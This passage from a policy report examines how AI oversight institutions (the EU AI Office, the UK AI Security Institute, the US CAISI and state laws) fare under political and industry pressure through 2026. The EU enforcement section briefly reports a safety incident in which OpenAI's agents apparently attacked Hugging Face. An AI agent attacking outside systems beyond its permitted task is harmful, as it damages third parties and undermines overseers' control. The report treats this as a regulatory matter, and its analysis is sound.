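The Act gives the Commission the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate legal entity, so a later Commission could merge it into another unit or move its staff without asking Parliament to change the law.

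The Commission is insulated from any single national government. No president or prime minister can dismiss the head of the AI Office, and changing the AI Act takes a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. But only the Commission can propose such a change, so the body that enforces the Act can also start the process of weakening it, and it has done so.

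The Office also has two jobs that can conflict, enforcement and promoting innovation. It reported on both at a meeting in November 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The US Atomic Energy Commission combined similar tasks until Congress split it in 1974.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act requires them to act independently and impartially, but the treaties protect the independence of data protection authorities only, so the legislature that wrote this requirement could also remove it. For sensitive uses such as policing and border control, countries must choose their data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, but they have more freedom for other uses. By August 2024, Iwańska and colleagues were warning that Italy and Denmark had picked authorities that depended on their governments.

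The Commission appoints outsiders to two advisory bodies. The advisory forum includes civil society alongside companies and academics, and the scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The forum's members lack the access to information and the right to prosecute that Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would give them, so they can object to weak enforcement but can't enforce the rules themselves.

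The coalition's divisions extended to the question of who should sit on these bodies. Iwańska and colleagues urged the Commission not to give forum seats to groups funded mainly by technology companies or to "longtermist" organisations, which focus on the distant future and on catastrophic risk. The forum's non-commercial co-chair comes from a digital-rights group, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe. The scientific panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped build a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk. Each camp therefore holds a leading position on one of the bodies.

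The right to complain is weakest for the most capable models. Anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system, such as a hiring tool. But the Act gives the formal right to complain about a general-purpose model only to companies that build their own products on it, and those companies may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. A watchdog can write to the AI Office or try to persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert, but it cannot demand a decision or sue for one under the Act, as noyb did in Sweden under data protection law. This is one reason groups with a complaint about a chatbot still turn to that law.

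### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act before most of its duties had begun. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates. Most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products such as medical devices and toys has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

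Some effects will outlast the delay. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from its first day.

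Officially, the Omnibus delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their authorities. CIVICUS blames pressure from the technology industry and the Trump administration. Both explanations are plausible, and they overlap. Iwańska and colleagues found that companies employed most of the experts on the committee writing the standards, while civil society had only a few representatives, but this does not show that companies slowed the work. Turning a right such as non-discrimination into a technical specification is difficult, and consulting more groups might have taken longer.

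The Omnibus makes it possible to test whether organised support protects a rule, because the same legislators reconsidered different parts of one law at the same time. The table also includes the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It was a separate bill, but it had many of the same supporters.

| Measure | Organised defenders | Main opponents | Position in December 2026 |
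|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Digital-rights coalition | Governments protecting police and border agencies | In force since February 2025 |
| High-risk duties | Digital-rights coalition, unions, consumer groups | Companies in many industries | Delayed by 12 to 16 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Fewer groups, several of them focused on catastrophic risk | AI developers and some large European companies | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
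| Liability Directive | Consumer and digital-rights groups | Business associations | Commission withdrew it in 2025 |

Coalition size does not predict these results. More than 100 groups and unions signed a letter in November 2025 opposing the Commission's plans, yet the high-risk duties they had worked on for years were delayed. The rules for general-purpose models had fewer dedicated defenders but kept their timetable, even though the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

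A better predictor of whether a measure survived is whether it already applied. The original bans and the duties on general-purpose models were in force when the Commission published its plan, and both survived. The high-risk duties and the Liability Directive were not in force, and the former were delayed while the latter was dropped. There were exceptions. The Commission's power to fine model developers and most of the rules requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI had not taken effect either, but they still started on schedule, though generators already on the market got four extra months to start marking their output.

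The number of companies affected may matter too. The high-risk duties cover employers, banks, insurers and manufacturers throughout Europe, and many of them could complain to their own governments about the cost. OSHA's critics had the same advantage in the 1970s. By contrast, the strictest duties on general-purpose models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American.

These results also qualify the lesson of OSHA's defence in 1980, that it is easier to block a change than to pass one. Supporters of the high-risk rules only had to stop the Omnibus, because the duties would otherwise have started automatically on 2 August. This legal advantage was weaker without finished standards and working authorities, because many legislators could reasonably think that keeping the original date would cause confusion.

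Civil society groups may still have limited the damage. The Commission first wanted to tie the new dates to the completion of the standards, which could have encouraged further delay, but the final law has fixed dates. Companies also like to know when a rule will start, so this change is not clearly a victory for the groups.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the bans can apply to a general-purpose image generator if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels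 Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators were therefore willing to add rules against a harm that voters easily understand, even while reducing the burden on business.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with annual sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

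Few people are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. If each evaluation took ten people three months, as in the hypothetical Model Inspection Office, the unit could complete about 14 a year. That might be enough for the most capable models, but a developer may release several versions in a year, and some staff will have other work.

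Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

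Organised groups are now pressing the Commission to go further. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which all work on AI risk, sent an open letter asking EU leaders to support full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and, if necessary, the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties rely on developers' own declarations, and ask for staff who can check them. The Future Society was founded in 2014, so at least one group that existed before frontier AI was deployed is defending the rules after their adoption.

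The advisory forum has had less time to make a difference. Iwańska and colleagues expected its members to be chosen in late 2024, but it held only its second meeting in November 2026, when it adopted its rules of procedure. The Omnibus was already law by then, so the groups that won a formal seat had almost no chance to use it during the first serious attempt to revise the Act.

The Act has also not yet outlasted the leadership that created it. Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president when the Commission proposed the Act, and she still holds the post. The Omnibus changes came from that same leadership, and a more hostile Commission might ask for larger ones.

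### A British institute that unions did not ask for

The British government created its AI institute without much help from civil society. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control of data, coordinated the letter. Its signatories included an international union confederation whose members represent 191 million workers.

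Civil society groups complained that the summit excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it concentrated on speculative risks from frontier models while employers and lenders were already using algorithms to dismiss workers and profile loan applicants. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said Britain would not rush to regulate. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce to test models inside government, and at the summit he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

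Even the groups he invited wanted something different. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), they asked for laws requiring independent tests of AI systems and for research free of industry influence, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, signed alongside the AI Now Institute, so the request came from both camps. The government instead relied on developers voluntarily letting the new institute test their models.

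Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would also make the AI Safety Institute more independent of ministers. Three months later the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore dropped some of the subjects that mattered most to the groups behind the Bletchley letter, but it continued to test for dangerous capabilities.

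The promised law has not been passed. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published their warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, on a website that still describes the Institute as a research organisation within a government department. The Institute has no statute of its own, no protected head and no power to demand access to a model. It is not an oversight institution in the sense used here, so its survival is better evidence of how an expert adviser would fare than of how a regulator would.

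### Why the Institute has lasted

By most measures the Institute is stronger than it was in 2023. It has survived a change of governing party and a later change of prime minister, when Andy Burnham took office in July 2026. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its yearly budget at about eight times its American counterpart's roughly $10 million, or some $80 million.

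Lewis's condition for termination, that the loss L exceeds the cost C, suggests an explanation. Closing the Institute would be easy, so C is low. But the Institute does not fine companies or block their products, and it gives ministers information they can't easily get elsewhere, so L is close to zero or even negative, and does not exceed even a low C. Ministers have also brought the Institute's leaders closer to their own work. In September 2026 its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

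Three years is also a short time. Lewis's American data imply a yearly termination risk of 3.9 per cent, at which 89 per cent of agencies would last three years (0.961 to the power of 3), most of them without any special protection. The Office of Technology Assessment, another expert body with few outside supporters, lasted 23 years before a new majority looking for cuts closed it. No British government has yet come to power wanting to close the Institute.

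The Institute's main weakness has been access to models. For a time in 2026, the US government blocked it from testing the newest American systems. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that testing had resumed by October. The block removed some of the Institute's working capacity but left its staff, budget and legal status unchanged, so the usual records of hollowing out would have missed it. A British statute could require a developer to cooperate before selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from forbidding the developer to share a model before release.

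The Institute's influence still depends on whether the prime minister listens to it, as Burnham did at the end of November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the Institute's directors told him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee. He also announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the Institute will publish proposals for international standards, and that Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI in 2027.

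None of this gives the Institute new powers over developers. In October the government said it would consider stronger legal protections and look at how to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on AI developers (quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her group had asked for binding rules at Bletchley and was still asking for them three years later.

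ControlAI, a newer group that began campaigning in 2023, has gone further by drafting a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and monitor the systems that might lead to it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Such bills rarely become law without the government's support, but the campaign could make it easier for ministers to propose something milder.

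If Parliament gave the Institute power to delay a model's release, the Institute would start to impose costs on companies, and L would rise. A later government with a solid majority could repeal the law in a single bill. The unions that signed the Bletchley letter have enough members to make repeal unpopular, but the Institute's current work on cyberattacks and biological weapons gives most of them little direct reason to defend it.

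## United States: the federal testing centre, state laws and the fight over preemption

The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute also has no statute of its own, so a president who wants less oversight can weaken it by executive decision. But the binding rules for frontier developers come from state legislatures, and he also has to deal with those. The usual proposal for doing so is preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter.

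### A testing centre under two presidents

President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Donald Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, but the institute continued to operate.

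In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for back doors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The centre therefore tests developers' models and also represents the developers' interests abroad, a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power.

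The centre kept testing models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, some of them renegotiated from earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

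The centre's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has been the centre's acting head since then.

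The administration also told the centre to stop publishing its test results, according to reports cited in a June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) to two White House officials. An executive order that month had asked the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Testing may therefore continue where watchdogs cannot see it, which would disable fire-alarm oversight even if the centre kept all its staff.

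Some of the centre's work was still published. In July NIST released a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited it in a letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026), but he complained that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a dangerous use. The partnership began in February 2025 and has continued through both changes of the centre's name.

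The second change, to CAISSI, came after an executive order in September required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the closer relationship might bring the centre more money.

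The centre's budget and number of tests do not show a serious decline. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts its funding at $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026. But the centre has lost staff, as ABC News notes, along with two directors and much of its public voice. Those losses matter more because it cannot fine anyone and mainly has credible information to offer.

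### Who stood up for the centre

The centre's most visible defenders have been legislators and AI companies. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie attributed the centre's survival in 2025 to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued that the centre's published tests help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

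None of this required the public to organise. Like its British counterpart, the centre is useful to politicians and cannot obstruct developers, so the support it has received is weak evidence of how a regulator would fare.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. By mid-September the full House had not yet voted on the bill, which will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January.

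A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would do less about the problems of 2026, because a president could still dismiss the director and tell the staff to keep their results secret. A duty to publish each evaluation by a fixed date, with exceptions for classified details, would at least give people grounds to complain if results were withheld.

### State laws and the groups behind them

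California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, failed in 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. For violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the state attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

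In California, groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Two of them, Encode and Economic Security California Action, are older than ChatGPT, and the latter belongs to a project that dates from 2016. The third was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which started in 2022, close to this report's dividing line. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting.

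Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups opposed it. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored the earlier bill, and the third, the Secure AI Project, was a newer group. The bill's lighter demands therefore explain its success better than any change in the strength of its supporters.

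Larger and older organisations did worse with their own AI bills that autumn. Newsom vetoed a bill from the California Labor Federation that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He also vetoed one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group founded in 2003, that would have restricted chatbots for minors. Those bills would have affected many more companies than SB 53 did. Established groups with millions of members can evidently still lose to a broad business coalition.

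New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, both active before ChatGPT's release, organised a letter from more than 150 parents asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it that December after negotiating the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million.

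| Bill | Main enforcement power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Fines linked to the cost of training | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |
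| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |

State attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws. Voters in both states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who dislikes the law cannot dismiss its enforcer. But neither law lets a union or watchdog sue a developer for breaking its own safety plan. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would let outside groups take over enforcement if an attorney general lost interest, but under these laws they can only complain.

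Federal pressure can also stop a state bill from passing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required safety plans and let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, so Republican voters did not seem to hold the bill against him.

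### Verification organisations and who pays them

An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by a government, that checks whether a developer is managing its risks properly. The idea appeals to legislators because governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. In California, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813, originally offered developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved private body certified their models. The bill's main advocate was Fathom, a non-profit founded after ChatGPT's release. Another California bill that year, AB 1405 by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of auditors and rules for their conduct.

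The two bills address different weaknesses. A legal shield gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it also encourages them to look for the easiest certifier and prevents injured people from suing. A register helps the public find out who audits whom, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hire a strict auditor.

In June 2026, Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law that would make such checks compulsory. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to their records, staff and systems. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal testing centre would license the auditors, and the developers would pay them.

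That arrangement tempts auditors to go easy on the developers that pay them. The draft covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model, a group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If an auditor's only clients were two of these companies paying equal fees, losing one over a harsh report would halve its income. Credit-rating agencies faced the same temptation before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

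A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. It could also revoke a lenient auditor's licence, but only while the regulator itself still functions. Private auditing is more durable in one respect, because a federal hiring freeze does not apply to private firms. But a hostile government could still license undemanding firms, and audits would then continue on schedule with less rigour.

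The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo says in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. The agreement may not last once a law has to settle who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. The Associated Press reports that in California, Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

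### Six attempts at preemption

In 2025, Republicans made the first serious attempt to stop states regulating AI by adding a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill. The House passed the bill by a single vote. In the Senate, Ted Cruz redrafted the moratorium so that states could lose federal money if they didn't comply. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

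The margin makes opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he was clearly going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, had agreed a five-year compromise with him shortly before and then abandoned it. A few days earlier, the moratorium had a realistic chance of passing in some form.

Its supporters tried again within months, as the table shows.

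| Attempt | What it would do | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Preempt state AI laws | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Create a Justice Department task force to sue states, and withhold some broadband money | In operation, but cannot repeal a state law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Declare that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
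| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Block state laws on AI development for three years | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Under revision |

House Republican leaders chose the defence bill because Congress has to pass one every year. Mint's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* points out that most members have little say over its contents and must vote yes or no on the final bill. The same article, which argues against preemption, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of voters opposed it and 19 per cent supported it.

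Trahan defended the preemption in the June draft as a fair exchange. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, she said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium, which she would not support. The draft would preempt only state rules on how developers build models. States could still regulate how people use them, and the preemption would end in 2029 unless Congress renewed it.

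The expiry date also applied to the draft's transparency and audit rules, so supporters of oversight would have had to win a new vote after three years or lose the federal rules. With nothing to enforce in the meantime, state enforcement offices might have lost their budgets and staff, leaving the states unable to resume full enforcement immediately.

A federal law's effect on state rules depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while the June draft generally allowed 15 days. Under a ceiling, developers covered by New York's rule would have 15 days to report. Under a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and the federal standard would apply in states with weaker rules or none.

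The FRONTIER Act began closer to a ceiling on state laws, because its section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas the table lists. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

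### What the groups did and what the states did

Most of the national organisations that fought preemption are much older than ChatGPT. The AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the June draft's preemption clause soon after it came out. The privacy group EPIC responded to each federal move. After the December 2025 order, its director argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that a president cannot block state laws by executive order alone. EPIC also filed comments telling the Federal Trade Commission that the agency had no power to block state laws.

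Child-safety groups had a more specific influence in 2025. Common Sense Media campaigned against the moratorium, as did parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. Blackburn, who had long worked on children's online safety, cited the risk to children as one of her reasons for abandoning the compromise. The later FRONTIER Act exempts state laws that protect minors, apparently because its drafters wanted to avoid repeating that fight. The exemption could also divide the opposition, because groups that care mainly about children have less reason to defend audits of frontier models.

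State officials had their own reason to oppose preemption, which would take away their power. In 2025, about 40 attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and 260 state legislators signed letters against the moratorium. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the draft's three-year freeze. It is harder for a Republican senator to ignore a letter from their own state's Republican governor than to ignore Public Citizen.

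The best way to separate the two influences is to look at cases where only one was present. Colorado's leaders gave up much of their own AI law after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC objected, without success, that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Connecticut, the governor wanted an AI law and signed one, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

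These cases suggest that advocacy groups can help state officials resist the federal government but have trouble protecting a state law that the state's own leaders no longer want. Two or three states are a small sample, and Colorado's law covered employers, lenders and other businesses, so it had more opponents than a frontier law would. The groups also contributed indirectly, because without Encode and its allies, California might have had no frontier law for its officials to defend.

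The November change to the FRONTIER Act probably owes more to the midterm elections than to either. Unions, consumer groups and state legislators had made the same objections in June. The bill introduced in July had narrower preemption but would still have overridden some stronger state laws. Trahan announced the floor 16 days after her party won control of the House.

### Election money on both sides

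Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First backs candidates who favour stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that one of Public First's committees had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

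| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races still uncalled |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives Leading the Future a success rate of about 85 per cent and Public First 59 per cent. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher rate doesn't show that its spending was more effective. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its spending has no effect.

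The best test of this spending was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat could discourage other state legislators from writing AI laws, though Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

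Bores's defeat also drew such strong objections from OpenAI employees that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. This is one of the clearer recent cases of a developer's staff changing what its leaders did. Both networks then spent little on contested seats in November. They put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into competitive general elections, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

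Political spending can buy access without buying votes. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. But an industry that mainly wants to stop laws needs only a few sympathetic senators. A spokesman for the group pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to help override a veto.

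Public First shows how quickly safety advocates can raise money, but it depends on a few large donors and is not an organised constituency like a union.

### Voters who care but do not belong

AI was a prominent issue in the elections. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

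That question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about rogue AI agents would both have said yes. Data centres were the more immediate concern for many, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a local data centre, but that the subject was not voters' most crucial issue. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

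Much of the difference comes from how the pollster asks the question, since a respondent can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. The AI figure therefore measures how many people care about the issue, but is weak evidence of how much they would give up for it.

Strong public concern is not enough to protect an agency. Suppose 60 per cent of voters in a district tell a pollster that they want AI safety rules, but none belongs to a group that follows AI policy. When a budget committee halves the testing centre's funding two years later, nobody tells those voters, and their representative hears only from the companies. If 2 per cent of them belong to a union with an AI officer, the representative may get several thousand messages before the vote. Polls in the 1970s favoured creating a Consumer Protection Agency, but its supporters still lost.

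Public concern can lead people to organise, as it did with the housewives and miners who campaigned for earlier safety laws. Campaigns against data centres are the most likely source of new members for a similar movement on AI, because they bring neighbours together to fight a particular building. It is unclear whether those people will also care about inspecting AI models after the building is approved or cancelled.

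Politicians have responded faster than voters have organised. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. It plans to draft bills and help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. A caucus can keep Congress's attention on an issue, but its members can lose their seats as easily as the politicians who set up an agency can.

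### New federal bodies without protected heads

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from firing the head of any new regulator that writes binding rules and punishes AI developers. The three main proposals for such a regulator therefore differ most in how much of its work could continue under a president who opposed it.

| | FRONTIER Act | Sanders and Casar | Jayapal |
|---|---|---|---|
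| New body | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Department of Artificial Intelligence | National AI Charter Authority |
| Main power | Licenses verification organisations | Approves advanced systems before release | Grants company charters and oversees testing |
| If officials do nothing | Existing models stay in use | Advanced systems stay unreleased | High-risk systems stay unreleased |
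| Stage | Introduced in July 2026 | Introduced in September 2026 | Framework published in October 2026 |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the under secretary would license the private assessors. Both officials would answer to the president. Because a model would stay on the market unless the secretary acted, a president friendly to a developer could protect it without repealing anything.

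A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would reverse that default. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before releasing a system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. An unstaffed department could not approve releases, so the companies would want it staffed. A president hostile to oversight would be more likely to appoint officials who wrote weak rules and approved everything quickly than to leave the department empty.

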